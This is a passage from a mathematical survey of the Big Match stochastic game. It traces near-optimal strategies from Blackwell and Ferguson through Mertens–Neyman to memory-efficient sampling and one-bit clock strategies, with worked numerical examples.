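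If only the endless game matters, he can use a smaller M, because the second term disappears. Flesch and colleagues give the condition for this case, which is M + 1 ≥ 1/(2ε) in the notation here. For ε = 0.01, M = 49 is enough.

In their paper on the Big Match with a clock, Hansen and colleagues call a strategy ε-optimal only if its guarantee holds both in every sufficiently long finite game and for the liminf of the average payoff. They say Blackwell and Ferguson's strategies meet both conditions. Strategies developed between 1974 and 1982 extended the result to all finite stochastic games, and they also rely on past payoffs.

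### No strategy guarantees exactly 1/2

He loses something however large he makes M, and no strategy can remove the loss completely. This follows from the general theorem about Markov strategies in the previous section, but there is also a short direct argument.

Whatever strategy Player 1 uses, Player 2 knows it, so she can work out at each stage the probability that he plays A, given that he has played only C so far. As long as that probability is 0, she chooses 1, and he earns nothing. At the first stage where it is a positive number p, she chooses 0. At every later stage, she chooses 0 or 1 by tossing a fair coin.

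If he plays A at that first risky stage, he gets 0 forever. Otherwise the coin limits his expected average to 1/2. Overall, his expected long-run average is (1 − p)/2, which is less than 1/2. If no risky stage ever comes, he never plays A, she chooses 1 forever, and he gets 0. Flesch and colleagues show that another game has no exactly optimal strategy by using a similar reply, in which she waits for the first stage at which he might stop.

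So a player who wants to earn anything against an endless run of 1s has to risk playing A at some stage, and she can choose 0 at the first stage where he does. He can make the probability p of playing A there as small as he likes, but not zero. Against the running-score strategy, this reply lowers his average much less than the worst case does. With M = 9 he plays A at the first stage with probability 1/100, and if she chooses 0 there and then tosses coins, his average is 0.495. To bring it down to 0.45, she has to keep steering the score, for example by alternating between 1 and 0.

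The argument applies to the limsup as well as the liminf, and also to long finite games. It doesn't depend on limited memory, so even if player 1 remembers everything, she can only guarantee a payoff within ε of 1/2. Player 2 does have an exactly optimal strategy, which is to flip her coin.

### The second strategy

Blackwell and Ferguson's paper contains a second family of near-optimal strategies. According to Hansen and colleagues, the strategies in both theorems keep the same score m, but only those in the second theorem use the clock.

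A player who knows both the stage t and his score m can work out his average so far, because he has seen (t − 1 + m)/2 zeros. A score of 10 means an average of 0.75 at stage 21 but 0.50025 at stage 20,001. Without a clock he treats the two situations alike. With the square rule he can still come as close to 1/2 as he wants, so he doesn't need a clock once he has a score.

### How much he has to remember

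Before stage t Player 2 has made t − 1 choices, so the score lies between −(t − 1) and t − 1. Over the first t stages it can therefore take 2t − 1 different values, the count Hansen and colleagues give. Under the square rule, the score takes fewer values once t is larger than M + 1, because Player 1 stops before it can drop below −M. It then ranges from −M to t − 1, which is t + M values, or about half as many when t is large.

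With M = 9, he needs 1,000,009 memory states for the first million stages. The score fits in 20 bits, whereas the full record of her choices up to that point takes 999,999 bits. The number of bits needed for the score grows like the logarithm of t, as Hansen and colleagues note in their 2016 paper. But the number of states has no upper limit, since she can raise the score as far as she likes by choosing 0.

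The score is also public memory. Its update is deterministic, so she always knows how likely he is to play A at the next stage. In the proof, the guarantee on his expected prospect holds whichever action she picks at each value of k, so letting her see the score before every choice does not weaken it. He only has to hide the random draw that decides between C and A at the current stage, and he can discard it afterwards.

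That draw can require smaller probabilities as the game goes on. At stage t he may have to play A with a probability as low as 1/(M + t)², which is about one in a trillion after a million stages of 0s. He could do this by tossing a fair coin about 40 times and playing A only if every toss comes up heads. The tosses do not count as memory, since he makes new ones at each stage.

Later strategies get by with far fewer states.

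## 1974 to 1982: the result is extended to all finite stochastic games

Blackwell and Ferguson's formula works for only one payoff table. Thirteen years later, Jean-François Mertens and Abraham Neyman published a strategy that gives the same kind of guarantee in every finite stochastic game, meaning one with finitely many states and actions. The player again keeps a running score, but he uses it to set how patient he is, and his patience determines what he plays. Mertens and Neyman built on two earlier results.

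### Absorbing games

Kohlberg (1974) proved in *Repeated Games with Absorbing States* that the values of the n-stage games converge in every absorbing game. If both players have the same information, as they do in the Big Match, the endless game also has a value, equal to this limit.

Hansen and colleagues outline Kohlberg's proof in their 2016 paper. He began with the generalised Big Match games, which are similar enough to the original that one of the 1968 strategies can be extended to them. He then reduced every other absorbing game to one of these.

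Shapley's discounted games show why the Big Match is a good model for the rest. Suppose Player 1 plays an optimal mixed action for the discount rate λ in an absorbing game of value v. Take any action of Player 2. Let a be his expected payoff at this stage, q the probability that play is absorbed, and b his expected payoff after absorption. Because his mixed action is optimal,

λ(a − v) + (1 − λ) · q · (b − v) ≥ 0.

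If her action pays him less than v now, it must therefore carry some chance of absorption at a payoff above v. If it carries a chance of absorption at a payoff below v, it must pay him more than v until then. In the Big Match, her action 1 is of the first kind and her action 0 is of the second.

In outline, Player 1 then replaces his original actions with two mixed ones. A cautious one plays the role of C, and a riskier one, which adds risk of absorption, plays the role of A. He uses a running score to decide how much weight to put on the riskier one. Kohlberg proved only that a suitable reduction exists, and Hansen and his co-authors gave a polynomial-time algorithm that finds it.

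### One limit for two kinds of value

In a general stochastic game, play can move back and forth among many states, so there may be no single irrevocable step for a proof to build on. In *The Asymptotic Theory of Stochastic Games* (1976), Truman Bewley and Kohlberg proved that the n-stage values and the discounted values of such games converge to the same limit as the players become more patient.

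In the Big Match both values are always 1/2, so they converge trivially. This is not the case in an absorbing game that Renault uses as an example.

| | Player 2 plays L | Player 2 plays R |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **T** | 0 | 1* |
| **B** | 1* | 0* |

Its discounted value is 1/(1 + √λ), which is 0.91 at λ = 0.01 and 0.99 at λ = 0.0001. Its values for one, two and three stages are 1/2, 4/7 and 21/34. Both values tend to 1, the first as λ tends to 0 and the second as the number of stages grows.

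The square root is typical, since Bewley and Kohlberg showed that for small λ the discounted value is always a power series in some fractional power of λ, such as √λ or the cube root. A pair of stationary strategies is optimal when λ, the action probabilities and the values satisfy finitely many polynomial inequalities. A theorem of Alfred Tarski makes it possible to eliminate the probabilities, leaving polynomial conditions that link the value to λ alone. A bounded function of this kind cannot keep oscillating as λ goes to 0, so it has a limit. Its total movement as it approaches the limit is also finite, which became important five years later.

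Renault extends the result to games with finitely many stages by showing that the difference between the n-stage value and the discounted value at λ = 1/n tends to zero. The n-stage values need not have a simple expansion, since Bewley and Kohlberg found a game in which they behave like (ln n)/n. *General limit value in zero-sum stochastic games* (Ziliotto, 2014) extends the limit theorem to a wider class of stage weightings, and *A formula for the value of a stochastic game* (2018) gives a tractable expression for the limit.

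None of this tells a player what to do when he doesn't know the horizon.

### The theorem of 1981

The abstract of Mertens and Neyman's *Stochastic Games* (1981) is one sentence: "Stochastic Games have a value." According to the fuller statement in their 1982 announcement, for every ε > 0 each player has a strategy that comes within ε of the limit value in every game of more than N stages, where N doesn't depend on the opponent's strategy or the initial state. The same strategy also comes within ε of the limit value in the infinite game, where Player 1's guarantee holds for the liminf average.

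Mertens and Neyman report that Monash had independently announced a weaker version, in which N may depend on Player 2's strategy. For any given number of stages, Player 2 could then choose a strategy that makes N larger, so Player 1 would have no guarantee for a game of any particular length.

In *Stochastic Games*, a 2003 chapter that reworks the proof, Neyman explains that Player 1 must keep the value of his future position from falling much and also make sure that the payoffs he collects along the way match that value. The first requirement is not enough on its own. In the Big Match, the only strategy that never lets the expected value of his position fall below 1/2, whatever Player 2 does, is to play C for ever, and this guarantees him only 0.

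### The strategy

The strategy needs a number s, a floor M below which s cannot drop, and a decreasing function λ(s) that turns s into a discount rate. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1. (M is no longer the 1968 parameter, although it plays a similar part.) Player 1 starts with s = M and repeats four steps at every stage:

1. He computes the discount rate λ(s).
2. He plays the mixed action that is optimal in the current state of the game with that discount rate.
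3. He observes his payoff x and the next state, and looks up the discounted value v of that next state at the rate λ(s).
4. He replaces s by s + x − v + ε/2, or by M if that is larger.

So s goes up when the player earns more than the game is worth and down when he earns clearly less. Renault notes that after high payoffs λ is small and the player is patient, while after low payoffs λ is larger and he plays for the shorter run. At every stage the player acts as if the discount rate were fixed, though he keeps changing it.

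The original version of 1981 and 1982 updated s only after blocks of stages. Neyman's chapter shows that blocks of length one are enough in finite games. The size of the bonus also varies between presentations. It is ε/2 in the 2025 paper by Hansen and colleagues, while Renault uses 4ε and gets within 8ε of the value.

### The strategy in the Big Match

The value of the Big Match is 1/2 at every discount rate, so while Player 1 is still playing C, s rises by 1 − 1/2 + ε/2 = (1 + ε)/2 after a payoff of 1 and falls by (1 − ε)/2 after a payoff of 0. He plays A with probability λ(s)/(1 + λ(s)), which is optimal for the discount rate λ(s).

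The function λ(s) = 1/s² works in this game and gives A a probability of 1/(1 + s²), which is similar in form to the 1/k² of 1968. With ε = 0.1, a payoff of 1 adds 0.55 to s and a payoff of 0 subtracts 0.45. Suppose s starts at its floor of 100 and she chooses 0, 0 and 1, which give payoffs of 1, 1 and 0. Then s goes to 100.55, 101.1 and 100.65. The probability of A starts at 1/10,001 and goes to about 1/10,111, 1/10,222 and 1/10,131.

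Until s hits the floor, it equals M + m/2 + εt/2, where t is the number of stages played and m is the 1968 score, the number of 0s Player 2 has chosen minus the number of 1s. The εt/2 term lets her choose 1 up to 55% of the time without pushing s down, so Player 1 tolerates a running average of 0.45. Following his prospect as in the 1968 proof shows that he gains a small surplus at every stage in return.

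While the game is active, the prospect is 1/2 − 1/s. Once the game is absorbed, the 1/2 becomes 0 or 1. At s = 100 the prospect is 0.49, and its expected value after the stage is about 0.490005 whether she chooses 0 or 1, a gain of roughly ελ(s)/2. Under the 1968 rule the expected prospect stayed exactly constant, because Blackwell and Ferguson could fit their formula to a single table. No such exact fit is available in a general game, so the gain has to cover the errors.

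The expected prospect never falls below 0.49. If he never plays A, his payoffs average at least 0.45 in the long run, because she could hold them lower only by bringing s back to the floor again and again, where he plays A with probability 1/10,001 each time and so would eventually play it. He therefore loses at most 0.01 through the prospect and at most 0.05 through the allowance, and guarantees at least 0.44.

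| | Rule of 1968 | Mertens–Neyman strategy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Change after she chooses 0 | +1 | +(1 + ε)/2 |
| Change after she chooses 1 | −1 | −(1 − ε)/2 |
| Probability of A | 1/k² | λ(s)/(1 + λ(s)) |
| At the lowest level | He plays A for certain | He plays A with a small probability and s stays put |
| Information needed | The Big Match table | The discounted values and optimal actions of the game at hand |

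The Mertens–Neyman strategy is more general than the 1968 strategy, but it needs much longer games to reach its guarantee. Against an opponent who always chooses 1, the 1968 player with M = 9 plays A by the tenth stage, and his guarantee is 0.45. The Mertens–Neyman player with a floor of 100 stays at the floor and waits 10,000 stages on average before he plays A. If the game ends after 10,000 stages, his expected average is about 0.37.

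### How fast the discount rate may fall

The choice of λ(s) is the delicate part of the construction, because it must satisfy two conditions that pull in opposite directions.

λ(s) has to fall fast enough for its sum over all s, or more exactly its integral from M to infinity, to be finite and small. Suppose she always chooses 0 in the Big Match. Then s climbs by 0.55 a stage, and at each stage he risks playing A at the wrong moment with a probability of about λ(s). With λ(s) = 1/s these risks add up to infinity, and he fails in the same way as a Markov strategy with an infinite sum. With λ(s) = 1/s² and a floor of 100, the total risk is about 0.018.

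In other games λ(s) must also not fall too fast. Whenever s changes, so does the discount rate, and with it the discounted value that Player 1 uses as a benchmark. The proof works only if each such change in value is a small fraction of λ(s), because the surplus that must offset it is only about ελ(s). In the Big Match the value never changes, so this condition always holds. In Renault's example the value is 1/(1 + √λ), which becomes s/(s + 1) when λ(s) = 1/s². Between s = 100 and s = 101 that value rises by about 0.0001, which is as large as λ(s) and some twenty times the surplus for ε = 0.1. A function that falls more slowly, such as 1/s^1.5, satisfies the condition there once s is large enough.

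For a given game, λ(s) = 1/s^(1+η) works if η > 0 is small enough, but how small depends on the fractional power in Bewley and Kohlberg's expansion. Their theorem bounds how quickly the value can change near λ = 0, and without that bound no rate of lowering λ would be safe. Hansen and colleagues use 1/(s ln² s), which works for every finite game. Its integral from M to infinity is 1/ln M, so the floor M must be about 22,000 to reduce the loss from this source to 0.1. With 1/s² in the Big Match, a floor of 10 is enough.

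### Memory

Like the 1968 score, the counter s is updated deterministically and is therefore public, but the guarantee still holds. With ε = 0.1, s moves in multiples of 0.05 and grows by at most 0.55 per stage. In the first million stages it can take at most 10,999,990 values, which fit in 24 bits. The 1968 score with M = 9 took 1,000,009 values over the same period. Both numbers grow linearly with the number of stages, as Hansen and colleagues state for all the near-optimal strategies from 1968 to 1981. In 2025 they replaced the counter with a randomised one and showed that public memory growing with the logarithm of time is enough.

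### Players who are unsure how patient they are

The theorem covers a player who knows only that the game is long. In *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games*, Neyman (2026) extends the idea to a player who knows its time preferences only approximately, such as a government whose members disagree about discount rates.

Neyman describes such preferences by an impatient valuation, a list of weights for the stages that add up to 1 and never increase. The n-stage average and discounting are examples. The distance between two valuations is the largest difference between their weights at any stage. He proves that in every finite zero-sum stochastic game, for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that, if the valuations in a set are all less than δ apart, a single strategy is within ε of optimal for all of them. The player can also choose strategies that change gradually with the valuation.

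Exactly optimal strategies lack this last property even when there is only one player. Suppose he can take 1 point now and nothing afterwards, or nothing now and 1 point at every later stage. He should take the immediate point if the weight on the first stage is above 1/2 and wait if it is below, so a tiny change in that weight can reverse his choice. With near-optimal strategies he can shift gradually from one choice to the other as the weight changes.

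If the valuation is known exactly, a Markov strategy is optimal in every finite zero-sum game. The Big Match is Neyman's standard example of how imprecision changes this. The 100-stage average puts a weight of 0.01 on each of its stages and the 10,000-stage average puts 0.0001 on each, so their weights differ by at most 0.0099 at any stage. All averages over 100 stages or more lie within 0.01 of one another in this sense. A player whose valuation is uncertain by 0.01 may therefore have to prepare for every horizon of 100 stages or more. However small the uncertainty, the player may still face every horizon above some length, and every Markov strategy does badly when the horizon is long enough.

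Neyman relates this to the sunk-cost principle. A strategy that has to do well under many valuations at once may need to depend on the past, because the same past can be better for some valuations than for others. In the Big Match, a long run of 0s has already served the short horizons well, so Player 1 can turn to protecting the long ones, while a run of 1s endangers the short horizons. Neyman lists some classes of games in which Markov strategies are enough for this kind of robustness, including single-player games, games with perfect information and irreducible games.

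## 1989 to 2016: finite automata, delayed information and slowly growing memory

The near-optimal strategies of 1968 to 1981 all use a counter that can grow without limit. In 1981 Robert Aumann proposed measuring a strategy's complexity by the number of states in the finite automaton that carries it out. Without a clock, Player 1 cannot cap the counter in the Big Match at a fixed limit, because any strategy with a fixed number of memory states then guarantees him only 0, even if he updates his memory at random and hides it.

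### Why a fixed number of states is not enough

Against a Markov strategy, Player 2 chooses 0 for a long time and then 1 forever. This fails against the calm-and-alert player of the first section, who becomes alert after each 1 and then plays A with probability 1/10. He stays calm during the 0s and scores a point on each. Once she switches to 1, he stays alert, so he soon plays A against a 1.

She can repair the plan by occasionally choosing 1 in the first phase. She picks a small probability η and a large number N. In each of the first N stages, she independently chooses 1 with probability η and 0 otherwise. After that, she always chooses 1.

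With η = 0.01, the calm-and-alert player now becomes alert about once in 100 stages, and he plays A after 1,001 stages on average. She still chooses 0 in 99% of the stages, so he almost always stops at the wrong moment. With N = 10,000, the chance that he is still playing when she switches is about 1 in 22,000, and his long-run average is about 0.01.

The same reply defeats every strategy with M memory states and no clock. Call a memory state live if, starting from it, some sequence of her choices gives him a positive probability of playing A at some stage, and dead otherwise. A dead state leads only to dead states. Let ρ be the smallest positive probability in his action rule and update rule. Both rules are finite lists, so ρ is above 0.

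From a live state, the shortest route to a state where he might play A visits no state twice, so it takes at most M − 1 updates. At each step she makes the required choice with probability at least η, and his memory moves the right way with probability at least ρ. At the end he plays A with probability at least ρ. Whatever live state he is in, he therefore plays A within the next M stages with probability at least (ηρ)^M. This chance comes round again every M stages, so she can choose N large enough that he is still playing and in a live state after N stages with probability at most η. At that point there are three possibilities:

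- He has already played A. Her choice at that stage was a fresh draw that he could not foresee, so he scored 1* with probability only η and 0* otherwise.
- He is still playing, in a dead state. He will never play A, she always chooses 1 from now on, and his average tends to 0.
- He is still playing, in a live state. He may yet score 1*, but the probability of this case is at most η.

His expected long-run average is at most 2η, and she can make η as small as she likes. The running average converges in all three cases, so the result holds for both the liminf and the limsup. In a game of n stages his expected average is at most 2η + N/n, so the result also holds for long finite games.

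She never uses his memory state, so hiding it doesn't help him. But she has to change her behaviour once, at stage N, so Grand-Clément and Vieille state the result for an opponent who can do more than repeat one mixed action.

The proof fails if he has a clock, because his probabilities can then shrink from stage to stage and there may be no smallest one.

### Drawing an automaton in secret

Her reply depends on his strategy only through M and ρ, so one choice of N works against every automaton that has at most M states and whose positive probabilities are all at least ρ. The same N therefore also works if he secretly draws one of many such automata before the game and then follows it.

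A player who draws his automaton at random from a finite list gains nothing, because the list amounts to one larger automaton with a random starting state. An infinite list puts no limit on the number of states he could end up with. However, Hansen and colleagues, in their paper on the Big Match with a clock, credit a 1989 master's thesis by M. Amitai at the Hebrew University with the result that no mixture over an infinite list is near-optimal.

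The reply above also shows why. Some automata on his list may be very large or use very small probabilities, but she can set M high enough and ρ low enough that he draws one beyond these limits with probability at most η. This adds at most η to his expected average, so the total is at most 3η.

### Deterministic updating needs a new state at every stage

Without a clock, then, his memory has to grow. How slowly it can grow depends on how he updates it.

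If his memory updates deterministically, any strategy that isn't worthless needs at least T memory states for the first T stages. The states he could be in can be listed stage by stage, beginning with his starting state and adding any new ones he could reach after each of her choices. If the list gains no new state at some stage, it never will again, because every state on it leads only to states already there. The list is then finite, and his strategy is worthless. Otherwise, the list gains at least one state at every stage, which gives the bound. Rasmus Ibsen-Jensen gave this bound in his 2012 doctoral thesis at Aarhus University.

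With M = 9, the running-score strategy of 1968 uses 1,000,009 states in the first million stages, nine more than the minimum.

If he updates at random, the same argument applies to the list of all states he could reach. But he may be very unlikely to reach most of them, and the 2016 strategies exploit this.

### Old information is good enough

Delaying information is another way to limit what a player knows about the past. Levy (2012), in *Stochastic games with information lag*, studied finite stochastic games in which a player observes the opponent's actions only after a delay that may grow with the stage number n.

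A fixed delay does little harm in the Big Match. In one version of the 1968 strategy, each extra point of score multiplies the probability of A by 1 − ε. If ε = 0.001, using a score that is ten stages out of date changes this probability by about 1%. A growing delay is harder to handle because the effect of the missing stages eventually exceeds any fixed margin, so the player has to react more and more gently as the game goes on.

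Levy found that a player can guarantee as much as with immediate information if the delay in information grows slowly enough, and gave criteria for its rate of growth. But in the Big Match, the player with the absorbing action can no longer guarantee as much if the delay grows too fast. *Stochastic Games with Information Lag* (Levy, 2009), the discussion-paper version, also covers absorbing games in which the players choose from infinite but compact sets of actions.

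A rough argument suggests when the delay grows too fast in the Big Match. If the game is divided into blocks as long as the delay, his chance of playing A during a block depends only on earlier blocks. As long as she keeps choosing 0, these chances must have a small sum, or he would end up at 0*, so by block k they are roughly 1/k or less. If she then switches to 1, they have to rise, but only by a moderate factor from one block to the next. Otherwise she could choose 1 in the blocks where he is unlikely to stop and 0 where he is likely to, as she does against the calm-and-alert player. Getting from 1/k to a sizeable chance therefore takes about log k blocks.

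He must finish this climb between stage n and about stage 2n, or his average payoff will have collapsed before he acts. If the delay is nearly as long as the game so far, the number of blocks up to stage n is not much more than log n, so log k is about log log n. He needs about that many blocks between stages n and 2n, so by this estimate the delay can be at most of order n/log log n.

### Looking at a few stages only

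Hansen and colleagues showed in 2016 that Player 1 can do without most of the information about Player 2's choices, not only the latest. Their idea comes from data streaming, a field of computer science that studies how to estimate properties of a long stream of data while storing very little of it. Player 1 looks at a small random sample of Player 2's choices and runs a version of the 1968 strategy on the sample alone.

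He divides the game into epochs, where epoch i lasts 2^i stages on average and consists of i sub-epochs with i² sampled stages each. To get these lengths, he samples each stage of epoch i with probability i³/2^i. This formula exceeds 1 for some early epochs, but they don't matter in the long run. In epoch 20, for example, he samples about one stage in 131, which gives 400 samples in each of the 20 sub-epochs, or 8,000 in about a million stages.

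At every stage that he doesn't sample, he plays C and leaves the rest of his memory alone. For the sampled stages he keeps a score ℓ, which is the number of 0s minus the number of 1s among the samples of the current sub-epoch. At a sampled stage he plays A with probability

ξ⁴(1 − ξ)^(i + ℓ)

as long as i + ℓ is positive, and with probability ξ⁴ otherwise. Here ξ is a small number that Hansen and colleagues set to ε². The score goes back to 0 at the start of each sub-epoch.

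He must remember five things: the epoch, the sub-epoch, the number of samples taken so far in it, the score, and whether he will sample the next stage. These have at most 4i⁴ combinations in a sub-epoch of epoch i, and at most 4i⁶ up to the end of epoch i. Since epoch i begins around stage 2^i, the number of states by stage T is a power of log T, and the number of bits is of order log log T. The memory rule is the same for every ε, and only the probabilities of A change.

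The table compares this bound with the running score at the end of some epochs.

| Epoch | Average length in stages | Sampled stages | Bits for the sampling strategy, at most | Bits for the running score, about |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 1 million | 8,000 | 28 | 21 |
| 32 | 4.3 billion | 32,768 | 32 | 33 |
| 64 | 1.8 · 10¹⁹ | 262,144 | 38 | 65 |
| 1,024 | 1.8 · 10³⁰⁸ | 1.1 billion | 62 | 1,025 |

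The bound only drops below the running score's memory after about four billion stages. After that the gap widens quickly.

For any δ > 0, the memory bound holds at all sufficiently late stages with probability at least 1 − δ. It can fail because the player could happen to sample every stage. Epoch i would then end after i³ stages, and he would go through the epochs and their memory states much too fast. In the worst case he still needs on the order of log T bits, by the list argument above.

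### Why sampling works

As in 1968, the proof has one part for plays in which he stops and one for plays in which he doesn't.

For the first part, fix a sub-epoch and a level d, and follow the score as it crosses between d and d + 1. The score goes up when she chose 0, in which case A would have lost, and down when she chose 1, in which case A would have won. Upward and downward crossings alternate, so the crossing before an upward one was downward. His probabilities of playing A at these two crossings differ only by the factor 1 − ξ, so his chance of losing at the upward crossing is at most 1/(1 − ξ) times his chance of winning at the downward one.

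Only the first crossing of each level from 0 upwards has no such partner. In a sub-epoch of epoch i, he loses at most ξ³(1 − ξ)^i in total through these first crossings. The epoch number appears in the exponent because he restarts the score infinitely often and each restart brings new unmatched crossings, so the losses have to shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. The total loss from these crossings over all sub-epochs of all epochs is less than ξ, so q₀ − q₁ ≤ 2ξ, where q₀ and q₁ are the probabilities that he ends at 0* and at 1*.

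For the second part, suppose the fraction of 0s in her sequence keeps returning to some level 1/2 − δ or below. Because the epochs double in length, each such dip lasts for a fixed share of some epoch. A late epoch has many sub-epochs, so at least one lies inside the dip and contains too few 0s. Among its i² samples, the 1s outnumber the 0s by an amount proportional to i², while chance shifts the score by only about i. For large i the score therefore very probably falls to −i, where he plays A with probability ξ⁴. This happens in infinitely many sub-epochs, so he eventually stops with probability 1.

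So unless he is certain to stop, her sequence must give him a liminf average of at least 1/2. Together with the inequality for q₀ and q₁, this guarantees him at least 1/2 − ξ.

The small memory makes him react very slowly. With ξ = 0.01 he guarantees at least 0.49, but the probability of A never rises above one in 100 million. Against an opponent who always chooses 1, he needs about 100 million samples on average before he stops, which he has collected only by the end of epoch 141, more than 10⁴² stages into the game. The square rule of 1968 with M = 49 has the same guarantee, and a player using it against this opponent plays A by stage 50.

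The strategy also requires that she cannot see when he is about to sample. If she could, she would choose 0 at the sampled stages and 1 at all the others. His samples would all be favorable, so with probability at least 1 − ξ he would never play A. He would then earn points only at the sampled stages, whose share of the game tends to 0.

Hansen and colleagues extended the strategy to all absorbing games using Kohlberg's reduction. The extended strategy again uses on the order of log log T bits of memory, plus a fixed number that depends on the game and on ε.

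### Less memory for the limsup

If the epochs grow faster than by doubling, he gets through fewer of them by stage T and uses fewer memory states. With epochs of about 2^(2^i) stages, the number of bits is of order log log log T, and with still longer epochs it can grow as slowly as he likes.

Hansen and colleagues proved that, for the limsup average, private memory without a clock is enough if it grows without bound, however slowly. It can grow as slowly as the inverse of the Ackermann function, which stays below 5 for every number that comes up in practice. A fixed number of states guarantees nothing, so unbounded growth is also necessary.

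His liminf average can be much lower, because very long sub-epochs let her hide a losing streak. Suppose a sub-epoch runs from stage 1,001 to stage 1,000,000, and she chooses 1 up to stage 10,000 and 0 for the rest. At stage 10,000 his average is at most 0.1, but less than 1% of his samples come from the losing streak, so he barely notices it. If she repeats this on ever larger scales, his average keeps falling to 0.1 or below and he is unlikely ever to stop. His limsup average is still close to 1, because she has to choose 0 most of the time.

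Hansen and colleagues left open whether some other strategy could come close to 1/2 on the liminf average with far fewer than log log T bits.

### The price in small probabilities

A player with few memory states has to use very small probabilities. In epoch i he samples a stage with probability i³/2^i, which is about (log T)³/T at stage T. Computer scientists call the reciprocal of the smallest positive probability in a strategy its patience.

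The automaton proof shows that a player with M states and smallest probability ρ stops or reaches a dead state within a number of stages of order (1/(ηρ))^M. To stay unpredictable for longer, he needs more states or smaller probabilities.

Hansen and colleagues turned this into a lower bound for strategies whose memory grows. Suppose that with probability at least 1 − δ his strategy stays within its first f(T) states up to stage T, for every T, and that f(T) is at most a quarter of log T to the base 1/ε. If the patience of these states is at most T^(1/(2f(T))) for all large T, she can hold his limsup average to at most δ + 2ε.

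Her reply repeats the automaton argument on larger and larger scales. She divides the game into phases, each 1/ε times as long as the one before. In some opening phases she chooses 1 with probability ε throughout. In each later phase she chooses only 1 until the last part, a fraction ε of the phase, when she again chooses 1 with probability ε. By the end of that part he has almost certainly either stopped, usually when she chose 0, or reached a state from which he cannot stop during the next run of 1s.

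For example, with five states at stage 10³⁰, the bound is 1,000, so he would need some probability below one in a thousand. The bound weakens as the number of states grows and becomes trivial once there are more than about log T states.

The sampling strategy has more states than that, and Hansen and colleagues showed that it can run on a single fair coin toss per stage with memory still of order log log T bits. The player divides each sub-epoch into blocks and uses the tosses in one block to decide whether he will sample in the next, at which stage, and whether he will play A there. He represents an event with probability 1/2^x by a run of x heads, so he only has to count up to x. For an event with probability 1/T he counts to about log T, which takes log log T bits. The even smaller memories that suffice for the limsup are too small for such a counter, so they may need probabilities that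 a fair coin cannot generate within the same space.

### A clock does not rescue deterministic updating

The sampling strategy uses no clock. Neyman had asked whether a clock and a fixed number of memory states are enough to do well in the Big Match. Hansen and colleagues gave a partial answer in 2016. They proved that every strategy with a clock, finitely many memory states and deterministic updating guarantees only 0 on the liminf average, so no such strategy is ε-optimal for ε below 1/2.

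The clock lets him reuse his states, so the earlier argument about lists of states doesn't apply. But because his updating is deterministic, Player 2 can work out his current state at every stage. The 2025 proof for publicly visible memory has a similar structure: she gradually builds up a set of combinations of stage and memory state where she can safely choose 1.

Secretly picking one at random from a finite list of these strategies isn't near-optimal either, according to Hansen and colleagues' paper on the Big Match with a clock.

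The abstract of the 2016 paper states that no Markov strategy, "even extended with finite memory", can ensure more than 0 in the Big Match. The theorem covers only strategies that update their memory deterministically, and the claim is false without that condition. Two years later Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Neyman presented a near-optimal strategy with a clock and two memory states, in which Player 1 updates the memory at random and keeps it hidden.

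## 2018 to 2023: a clock and one hidden bit are enough

At a 2018 conference, Hansen and colleagues presented a strategy that uses a clock and two memory states (one bit). The journal version appeared in 2023. The strategy must update its memory randomly, because a clock and a fixed number of states guarantee only 0 when updates are deterministic.

Their theorem says that for every ε > 0, Player 1 has a strategy of this kind that guarantees him at least 1/2 − ε whatever Player 2 does. The guarantee holds for his expected liminf average in the endless game and for his expected average in every game of at least T stages, where T does not depend on Player 2's play. Player 1 has to hide the bit, because a fixed number of publicly visible memory states guarantees him nothing.

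Hansen and colleagues use payoffs of 1 and −1, which make the value of the game 0 and simplify the arithmetic.

### A secret test in each epoch

The clock lets Player 1 divide the game into epochs whose lengths he fixes in advance. In each epoch he tests Player 2's choices, and at the end he forgets the result and starts again. The test depends on the epoch's length s, in rounds, and on a small number ε; p denotes 1 − ε.

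At the start of an epoch he makes two secret draws:

- He draws a candidate round, the only round of the epoch in which he may play A. Round j is the candidate with probability ε · p^(s−j). These probabilities add up to 1 − p^s, so with probability p^s there is no candidate and he plays C throughout.
- He decides for each round separately, with probability 1 − p², whether he will sample her choice there.

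In the candidate round, he plays A if every choice he has sampled so far in the epoch was a 1. Once he samples a 0, he plays C until the next epoch.

Late rounds are likelier candidates than early ones, since the probability grows by a factor of 1/p from one round to the next. Her 0s work against this, because each of them leaves the stop standing only with probability p². Suppose that before some round she has chosen 1 exactly d times more often than 0 in this epoch. Multiplying the two effects shows that he plays A in that round with probability

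ε · p^(s−1−d).

So each 1 she chooses multiplies the probability of A by 1/p, and each 0 multiplies it by p. This works like the running score of 1968, except that he does not store it. Her choices are reflected only in the probability that the stop is still in place when the candidate round arrives.

### Two memory states

Storing the candidate round would take more than one bit, but the player doesn't have to draw it in advance. He can decide in each round whether it is the candidate, and remember only whether stopping is still possible.

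Write qⱼ for ε · p^(s−j). At the start of every epoch his memory state is "possible". In round j he plays A with probability

qⱼ / (1 − q₁ − … − qⱼ₋₁),

which is the chance that round j is the candidate, given that no earlier round was. If he plays C and she chooses 0, he changes his state to "off" with probability 1 − p². If she chooses 1, he leaves it alone. In the state "off" he plays C for the rest of the epoch.

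This gives the same probabilities as the two secret draws, because the draw of the candidate round doesn't depend on the sampling. She has seen only C so far, so she can calculate the probability that the stop is still possible, but she can't tell whether it is.

He uses the clock to know which epoch and round he is in and when to go back to "possible". If the stage number counted as memory, he would need more bits than the 2016 sampling strategy uses.

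### An epoch of four rounds

If ε = 0.2, then p = 0.8. In an epoch of four rounds, he samples each of her choices with probability 1 − 0.64 = 0.36. The epoch has no candidate with probability 0.8⁴ = 0.4096.

| Round | Probability that it is the candidate | Probability of A if the stop is still possible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1024 | 0.1024 |
| 2 | 0.128 | 0.1426 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.2079 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.3281 |

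Suppose she chooses 0, 1, 0, 1. He plays A in round 1 with probability 0.1024 and loses, because she chooses 0. He plays A in round 2 if that round is the candidate and he did not sample her first choice, which has probability 0.128 · 0.64 = 0.0819, and he wins. In round 3 he plays A with probability 0.16 · 0.64 = 0.1024 and loses. In round 4 he must have sampled neither of her two 0s, so he plays A with probability 0.2 · 0.64² = 0.0819 and wins. Altogether he wins with probability 0.1638 and loses with probability 0.2048, and otherwise the game goes on.

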